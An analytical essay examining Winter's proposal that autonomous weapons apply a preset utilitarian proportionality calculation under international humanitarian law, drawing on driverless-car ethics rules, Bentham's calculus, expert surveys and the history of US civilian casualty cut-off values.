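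Winter also relies on article 35(2)'s ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which he traces to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The states that signed the declaration gave up small exploding projectiles because disabling enemy soldiers is enough, and such projectiles would uselessly add to their suffering. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, treats article 35(2) as a rule of necessity. McMahan explains that a test of necessity compares an attack with other ways of achieving the same aim, while a test of proportionality compares it with doing nothing. An exploding bullet might bring a large military gain and still be unlawful because an ordinary bullet would have achieved the same gain.

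Article 35(2) takes the suffering of combatants into account, so in that respect it is closer to Bentham than the rule protecting civilians is. But it could lead to a conclusion that Winter would not want. Wood grants supporters' claims that autonomous weapons aim better than people, process information faster, and can move closer before firing because nobody has to worry about their survival. He argues that such capable machines would seldom need to kill, so building them to kill would violate the article.

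A consistent utilitarian would also insist on comparing alternatives. Hurka notes that one could build necessity into proportionality by comparing the net effects of every available tactic. By contrast, an attack passes Winter's test whenever its gain exceeds its harm, even if striking an hour later would achieve the same gain and harm nobody. Other rules of IHL may still forbid such an attack.

### Weighing without utilitarianism

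Winter could keep his method without calling it utilitarian. A programmer needs a list of gains and harms, a weight for each and a threshold, and none of this requires everyone's happiness to count equally. A state could leave enemy combatants out of the sum, ignore economic benefits, rule out civilian targets and set *w* well above one, and the weapon would still be calculating consequences. Even McMahan would not object to this more modest claim, since he accepts that proportionality concerns consequences.

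Winter also does not have to accept that a theory of individual rights should dictate the law. *Limiting the Killing in War* argues that rules of combat cannot track the rights of each individual adversary, and that rules claiming to do so are "hypocritical and/or unworkable". A cruder rule may be the best the law can achieve. Utilitarians could even support such a rule because it reduces suffering over many wars, although the soldiers who follow it never calculate anyone's happiness. Hurka defends the law's equal treatment of both sides partly on these grounds. Armies usually believe that their own cause is just, so a law that gave more freedom to the just side might make wars more destructive.

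This is the best version of Winter's argument, but it leaves him without his answer to the moral critics. He could set Kant aside because he thought the law was already utilitarian. If the law only requires weighing some consequences, and doesn't specify how much each counts, then whoever programs the weapon must choose the weights and defend them. They can't rely on Bentham's principle for this once they have departed from it. Hurka, after a long attempt to clarify the moral rule, says there is obviously no precise formula, "such as that 2.7 enemy lives equal one of ours".

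### The comparison with driverless cars

Winter also draws support from machines that already have to distribute harm. He opens his article with a case from the British philosopher Philippa Foot, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two tracks, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Most people would steer towards the one, apparently because they are counting lives. But in a well-known variant, which appears in IBTimes UK's *Driverless cars must kill animals and damage property before injuring humans*, most people say they would not push a large man in front of the train to save the same five, and counting lives does not explain that answer. Foot's case comes from an essay on double effect, the doctrine that Trumbull argues underlies proportionality.

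A more basic difference between the tram case and an attack is that Foot's driver will kill somebody whatever he does, whereas a commander can decline to attack. People on the commander's own side may die as a result, but the choice is then between killing some people and failing to protect others, and McMahan and Bentham disagree about that choice.

Carmakers faced the problem before governments did. At the 2016 Paris Motor Show, a Mercedes-Benz manager said that if only one person could be saved for certain, the car should save "the one in the car". Winter finds the bluntness shocking. He rejects the approach for weapons, which have no passengers and, under IHL, may not simply favour one side. He prefers a survey that Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues published in *Science* in 2016. Respondents overwhelmingly approved of cars programmed to minimise casualties, but did not want to buy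 one and preferred a car that would protect them.

Winter attributes the second finding to the survival instinct. The finding may matter more than he allows, because states buy the weapons. A government might praise a weapon that gave full weight to enemy civilians and then order one that favoured its own soldiers. Public approval of cars that minimise casualties is also no evidence of what the proportionality rule means.

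Winter relies most on the German ethics commission. He dates its report to 2016, but the commission first met that September, and acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017) records that it presented the report on 20 June 2017. The wrong date is harmless, but his reading of the commission's rules is a bigger problem.

Under Rule 9 of the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Winter sees this as the beginnings of a qualified utilitarian solution. He also reports the rule's ban on distinguishing between people by age, sex or physical condition. He leaves out the sentence between these two provisions, which prohibits offsetting victims against one another. The commission explains that it rejects sacrificing one person to save several others, even in an emergency.

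The commission reconciled these positions by looking at what people know when they write the program. Programming that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compared this to vaccination, which protects everyone although it will injure a few people nobody can identify in advance. In an interview published as TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member contrasted this with shooting down a hijacked airliner, which Germany's constitutional court has ruled out. The people on board are real and identifiable, and the state would be deciding to kill them.

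An attack in war looks more like the airliner case, because the strike raises the risk to civilians beside the target in order to lower somebody else's. Rule 9 also forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing uninvolved people, and in war the civilians are the uninvolved people. Applied to the battlefield, the rule would prohibit a good deal of incidental harm that IHL permits. The commission could not agree, however, on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the only issue is how many it can save.

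Winter reads rule 8 more accurately. Under that rule, programmers cannot standardise a decision between one human life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. But he adds that the commission would hand control back to the driver in such cases, and rule 8 contains no such instruction. Rule 17 requires designs that make abrupt handovers virtually unnecessary, and rule 19 requires the car to reach a "safe condition" by itself in an emergency. Winter considered only two options for hard cases, a human at the controls or values set in advance. The German rules suggest a third, in which the machine defaults to a safe condition. The closest equivalent for a weapon would be to hold its fire.

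Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, reports that Germany's later legislation, the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021, requires an accident-avoidance system but regulates moral dilemmas only in part. He would go further than the commission, arguing that the European Convention on Human Rights gives minimising harm a prominent role and might even require offsetting lives. That is closer to what Winter wanted from the German rules, though it concerns road accidents and not attacks.

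The vaccination argument may be more useful to Winter than the rule he quoted. Civilians in a town under attack could have reason to prefer an assault by programmed weapons to one by human soldiers if it lowered the risk to every one of them. They could accept that argument without being utilitarians, but somebody would first have to show that the weapons do lower the risk.

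## How the calculation would work and whom it would protect

Whether programmed weapons would lower the risk to civilians depends on what they calculate and what numbers people give them. Winter's version of the hedonic calculus compares total military gain with total harm. Even if one accepts that test in place of the treaty's looser word "excessive", people must still decide what to count in each total and how much weight to give it.

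### What goes into each total

Bentham listed fourteen kinds of pleasure and twelve kinds of pain, including the pleasures of wealth, a good name and malevolence, and the pain of awkwardness. Winter adapts this list for war by starting from Additional Protocol I, which limits gain to military advantage and harm to death, injury and property damage. Where it is unclear whether something counts, he wants states to include it by default, because leaving out a real gain or harm would distort the result.

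It is often unclear which effects should count. Bombing a power station might push the enemy government towards a ceasefire, which is more a political benefit than a military one, but Winter notes that the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission counted such pressure when it found an Ethiopian attack on a power station proportionate. As for harms, burning buildings give off toxic smoke, and people who witness the aftermath of an attack may suffer psychologically for years. Winter finds some support in the Protocol for counting mental harm, but he concedes that it is harder to predict than wounds.

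States must also decide how broadly to measure the gain from an attack. Suppose a weapon destroys a tank during an assault on a military base. On a narrow reading, the gain is the lives and property that this tank would otherwise have destroyed. On a broad reading, it is the value of destroying the base. Under Canada's military manual, an attack offers an advantage if it contributes to "the success of the overall operation". The United Kingdom refers to "the attack considered as a whole". This wording is arguably narrower, but Winter treats the two as the same view and lists ten other states that share it.

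Winter prefers the broad reading because a utilitarian should count every benefit. He recognises that if officers could count the goal of the entire war, such as overthrowing a government, a very high number of deaths would seem proportionate. To prevent this, he would measure harm just as broadly. He cites the legal scholar R. J. Barber, who sees a "logical inconsistency" in taking a broad view of advantage and a narrow view of suffering. He also cites McCormack and Mtharu, who argue that attackers who count campaign-wide advantage should also count the civilian damage they expect in the medium and long term. A strike on an electricity substation might kill nobody that day but kill hospital patients a week later, when the generators run out of fuel.

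Advantage and harm should be read equally broadly, as Winter says. But many states have adopted a broad reading of advantage while resisting one of harm, a position he calls "perverse". A state could program the same imbalance into a weapon, which would then produce biased results even though its arithmetic was correct.

### A common unit

Critics of any such calculation object that civilian lives and military advantage are incommensurable, meaning they lack a common unit. Winter quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer, who called proportionality "a hard criterion to apply" because there is no stable view of the values against which to measure war's destruction. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt thought people would broadly agree about extreme cases, but that cases would get harder towards the middle. In *Analogy at War*, Noll (2013) states the requirement more exactly, saying that proportionality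 presupposes a third element to which both the losses and the advantage can be related.

Winter takes that third element from Newton and May, who suggest counting lives on both sides. Harm is measured in lives lost and injuries inflicted, and gain in lives saved and injuries prevented. If a rocket launcher would have killed twenty people, destroying it counts as a gain of twenty lives.

Expressing a target's value in lives works best when the target is about to kill somebody. It is harder with a bridge or a radar station, whose value as a target depends on what an army can do once it is destroyed. For the fuel depot, an officer would have to estimate how many people the halted tanks would have killed in that week, which depends on what both armies do next. The calculation also needs a baseline. An invader could save most of its soldiers by withdrawing, so "lives saved" makes sense only if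 the programmer assumes that the war will continue and asks how many more people would die without the strike. Newton and May themselves recommend comparing similar things only "whenever feasible".

Counting lives therefore answers part of the objection. It gives the two totals a common unit, but converting a military advantage into lives requires a forecast that is subject to much of the original uncertainty. It also doesn't settle how many lives saved would justify killing one civilian.

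### Bentham's seven dimensions

Winter next has to compare different kinds of harm, such as one death and a dozen serious injuries. For this he turns to the seven dimensions by which Bentham measured a pleasure or pain:

1. Intensity is how strong it is.
2. Duration is how long it lasts.
3. Certainty is how likely it is to happen.
4. Propinquity is how soon it will come.
5. Fecundity is the chance that it will lead to more of the same kind, as when an injury costs a family its income.
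6. Purity is the chance that it will not lead to the opposite kind. A military success that provokes reprisals is impure.
7. Extent is the number of people it affects.

Winter expresses the results in "hedons" and "dolors", units of pleasure and pain, but he does not show how to combine the dimensions. The obvious way is to multiply the number of people by the probability and by a weight for severity, then add the later effects. Most of the dimensions fit that scheme, but giving more weight to nearer harms (propinquity) would weaken the broad view of harm that Winter wants, because a patient's death next month would count for less than a death today.

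Bentham did not think anyone could apply his method with mathematical precision to every judgement. Winter mentions this and replies that "technology has finally caught up with Bentham", since computers can now do the sums quickly. But speed was only part of the difficulty. Somebody also has to supply the weights, and once they have, a person can add up a few expected deaths on paper in a minute.

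Winter leaves it to people to set the weights and argues that governments already set similar numbers. For example, the US Department of Transportation put the "value of a statistical life" at $9.6 million in 2016. Economists use such figures to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If each of 100,000 people would pay $96 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $9.6 million to prevent one expected death. Winter acknowledges that the US Environmental Protection Agency insisted the figure was not a price on any individual's life and was seeking to move away from the concept.

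The precedent shows that a government can publish a number for something as sensitive as death and use it consistently, but it doesn't supply the number Winter needs. If both totals are already in lives, multiplying each by $9.6 million doesn't change how they compare. A road safety budget also seldom requires officials to kill some people to save others, so the figure can't be used to decide whether a civilian killed should count the same as a soldier saved.

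### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. An autonomous weapon finds a rocket launcher beside a block of flats. It calculates a 0.6 chance that destroying the launcher will save 20 lives, so the expected gain is 0.6 × 20 = 12. It also calculates a 0.9 chance of killing five civilians, or 4.5 expected deaths, and estimates that ten more will be injured. The people who set its values counted each injury as 0.3 of a death, so the injuries add 3. The total harm is 7.5, which is less than 12, so the weapon may fire.

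If the state had given civilian harm double weight, the harm would rise to 15 and the weapon could not fire. It also could not fire if the state kept the original weight but counted six further deaths expected in the following months, perhaps because the blast would cut off the district's clean water, which would bring the harm to 13.5.

Finally, suppose the state credits the strike with the gain from the whole operation, which it expects to save 30 lives. The weapon may then fire in either case.

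| What the state counts | Gain | Harm | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The strike alone | 12 | 7.5 | Permitted |
| The strike alone, with civilian harm doubled | 12 | 15 | Forbidden |
| The strike alone, with six long-term deaths | 12 | 13.5 | Forbidden |
| Whole-operation gain, with civilian harm doubled | 30 | 15 | Permitted |
| Whole-operation gain, with six long-term deaths | 30 | 13.5 | Permitted |

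The launcher, the flats, the people in them and the method are the same in every row, and only the state's choices differ. Bentham's principle offers a reason to count the long-term deaths, but it doesn't supply a figure for an injury. Any figure above 0.75 would forbid the original strike. So would any civilian weight above 1.6, and McMahan's illustration implies a weight of 17 or more.

Crediting one strike with the gain from a whole operation can also permit excessive harm. Suppose the operation consists of four such strikes, each with a weighted harm of 15. Each passes when its harm is compared with the full gain of 30, yet together they cause harm of 60 for that same gain. Winter's demand for equal breadth would prevent this if the programmer compared the operation's total harm with its total gain. But the calculation for the first strike would then have to include the number of strikes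 still to come.

### Calm experts and frightened soldiers

Winter argues that preset values could protect civilians better, partly because soldiers decide in confusion and at personal risk, whereas lawyers, ethicists, officers and policymakers could agree on values calmly beforehand. The machine would then apply those values without any desire to save itself. Quist's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* cites a similar warning from the psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Amichai Cohen that gut instinct and emotion can cut short the deliberation that proportionality requires.

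Stress can distort what people perceive. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack them. The ship's computers correctly showed that the plane was climbing, and the official investigation concluded that stress may have played a major role. But the crew had misidentified the target, so better proportionality values would not have saved the passengers.

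Removing fear and haste would improve decisions about proportionality only if calm people made them well. Statman and colleagues tested something close to this in their experiment on expert judgement. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academic experts in law and moral philosophy, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Each participant read two military scenarios and judged how much incidental harm to civilians would be legitimate.

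The academics and officers understood the principle in the abstract but still disagreed. In the researchers' tests, they did well at resisting bias and responding to the relevant facts, unlike the laypeople. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, compared the missing number to a coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths, and said that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

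The questionnaire covered only two scenarios, and people may decide differently when lives are at stake. But its artificial setting is useful for assessing Winter's proposal, because his panel would also work on paper and away from danger. Its members would probably understand the rule and still disagree about the number. They could vote or take an average, which would at least make every weapon apply the same value. This would help civilians somewhat, since their safety now depends partly on which officer is on duty. But it would not show that the chosen value was right, and if the value was too permissive, every strike would repeat the mistake.

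Given the disagreement, Cohen, who directs the institute's programme on national security and democracy, would instead concentrate on the process before an attack and on investigating harm to civilians afterwards.

Winter hopes that publishing the values would encourage states to give harm extra weight, and suggests that they might agree on values in peacetime or at the outbreak of a war. Public opinion might help, but evidence about what the public wants is mixed. PsyPost describes six studies in which thousands of Israeli and American participants named the highest number of unintended civilian deaths they would accept in a strike on a military headquarters. Their political views influenced the number. Valentino reports in *Inconstant Care* that Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to prefer protecting their own forces over avoiding foreign civilian casualties.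 Nationalism and beliefs about whether soldiers had consented to the risk helped explain people's preferences.

An autonomous weapon removes some of that conflict because no soldier has to move closer to danger for it to aim more carefully. The conflict returns when a strike is meant to protect troops elsewhere. Voters might then want a government that published its values to count its own soldiers for more.

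### Casualty limits in practice

Armed forces have already used preset numbers, though with humans making the decisions. For years the US military used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher approval. According to Lawfare, the United States and its allies developed it partly because commanders under pressure need rules they can apply quickly. The NCV was a number they could use in operations, whereas the legal standard is only "excessive", but it did not determine whether a strike was lawful.

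The origins of preset numbers complicate Winter's hope that they would restrain attacks. In an account published by Defense Daily in 2021, retired Air Force colonel Peter Gersten traced them to 7 October 2001, when an American drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer blocked the strike because four people nearby might have been civilians. Gersten says that US Central Command held a conference several months later to set numbers in advance, largely so that lawyers could not second-guess commanders. Under a limit of six, the four possible civilians would not have stopped the strike.

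The limits then varied with the target and the politics of the war. Defense Daily gives a limit of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reports a limit of 26 for some targets in Iraq during the troop surge that began in 2007, and nine in Afghanistan in 2010. In the war against Islamic State, most targets had a limit of zero for a long time, but from late 2015 commanders could risk up to ten civilian deaths in certain areas. Such an area could be as small as a city block, and the permission might last only hours. Officials considered the target's value and how sensitive the local population was to a foreign military presence. Local sensitivity is a sensible strategic concern, but it does not change how much a civilian's life is worth.

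The limits also did not always bind. Gersten said that when he asked for authority to exceed one, his superiors told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". Winter's proposal has an advantage here. An autonomous weapon that had lost its communications could not ask for such authority, so if its programmers had set it to hold fire above a limit, that limit would be firmer than the American one, at least until someone changed the software.

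Commanders with a high limit also won't necessarily use all of it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian casualties are not inevitable* (2017), Nick McDonell calculated that a limit of ten deaths per strike would have allowed 45,890 civilian deaths in the 4,589 strikes the coalition acknowledged in 2016. The monitoring group Airwars had counted at least 2,831 deaths, and the United States had confirmed only 220. McDonell found that officers generally tried to avoid killing civilians. An account in War on the Rocks, by someone involved in the American campaign in Iraq, describes delaying strikes when a drone feed showed ambiguous figures. Avoidable harm routinely led to investigations and could end careers. Those consequences would not deter a machine, so programmers would have to build the extra caution into the values or the rules for using them.

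Preset limits protect only the civilians whom somebody has counted. In March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. Defense Daily reports that the officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there. An investigator concluded that the officer would have refused had he known. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, recalled using old census figures to estimate how many people were near targets, and said that the military did not check its predictions against actual deaths. A weapon with better sensors might count people in the street more accurately, but it could still miss families sheltering in a basement.

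The Pentagon dropped the cut-off values in 2018, saying it had not found them "effective or useful". Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. But David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a limit of zero backfired by prolonging the war and giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Without reliable comparisons of expected and actual deaths, it is hard to say how much harm the limits prevented. Woods's view supports Winter only if states choose low values, and states could cite Deptula's argument as a reason not to choose them.

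Publishing the values could also help an enemy use civilians to protect its targets. When McDonell asked for the limit in Iraq, a US Army spokesman refused to give it because the enemy could use it to work out how many civilians to keep near a target. The danger may be greater with a machine that follows its limit exactly. If an enemy knew that the limit for a missile launcher was two civilian deaths, it could park the launcher next to a family of five. Keeping the values secret would avoid this but prevent the public scrutiny Winter relies on.

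Israel's campaign in Gaza shows how quickly a government can loosen its limits on civilian harm. JINSA, an American think tank that defends the Israeli military's conduct, acknowledges that early in the campaign Israel authorised tactical commanders to carry out strikes with higher expected civilian harm. JINSA was responding to a New York Times investigation, and accused the newspaper of inferring from the permission alone that commanders had caused more harm. The distinction is fair, as the American figures show, and Israel maintains that its strikes comply with international law. But the authorisation is not in dispute. Israel relaxed its limits after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when the pressure to strike was greatest. A government could make the same change across a fleet of autonomous weapons with one software update.

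An agreement between states could make such changes harder, and Winter thinks one may be easier to reach than a ban. The rule's history gives some reason to doubt this. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) says the 1977 Protocol doesn't define "excessive" because the negotiators needed an ambiguous compromise between humanitarian and military interests. Governments would now have to agree on a specific number, and they would need some way to check that each other's weapons were using it.
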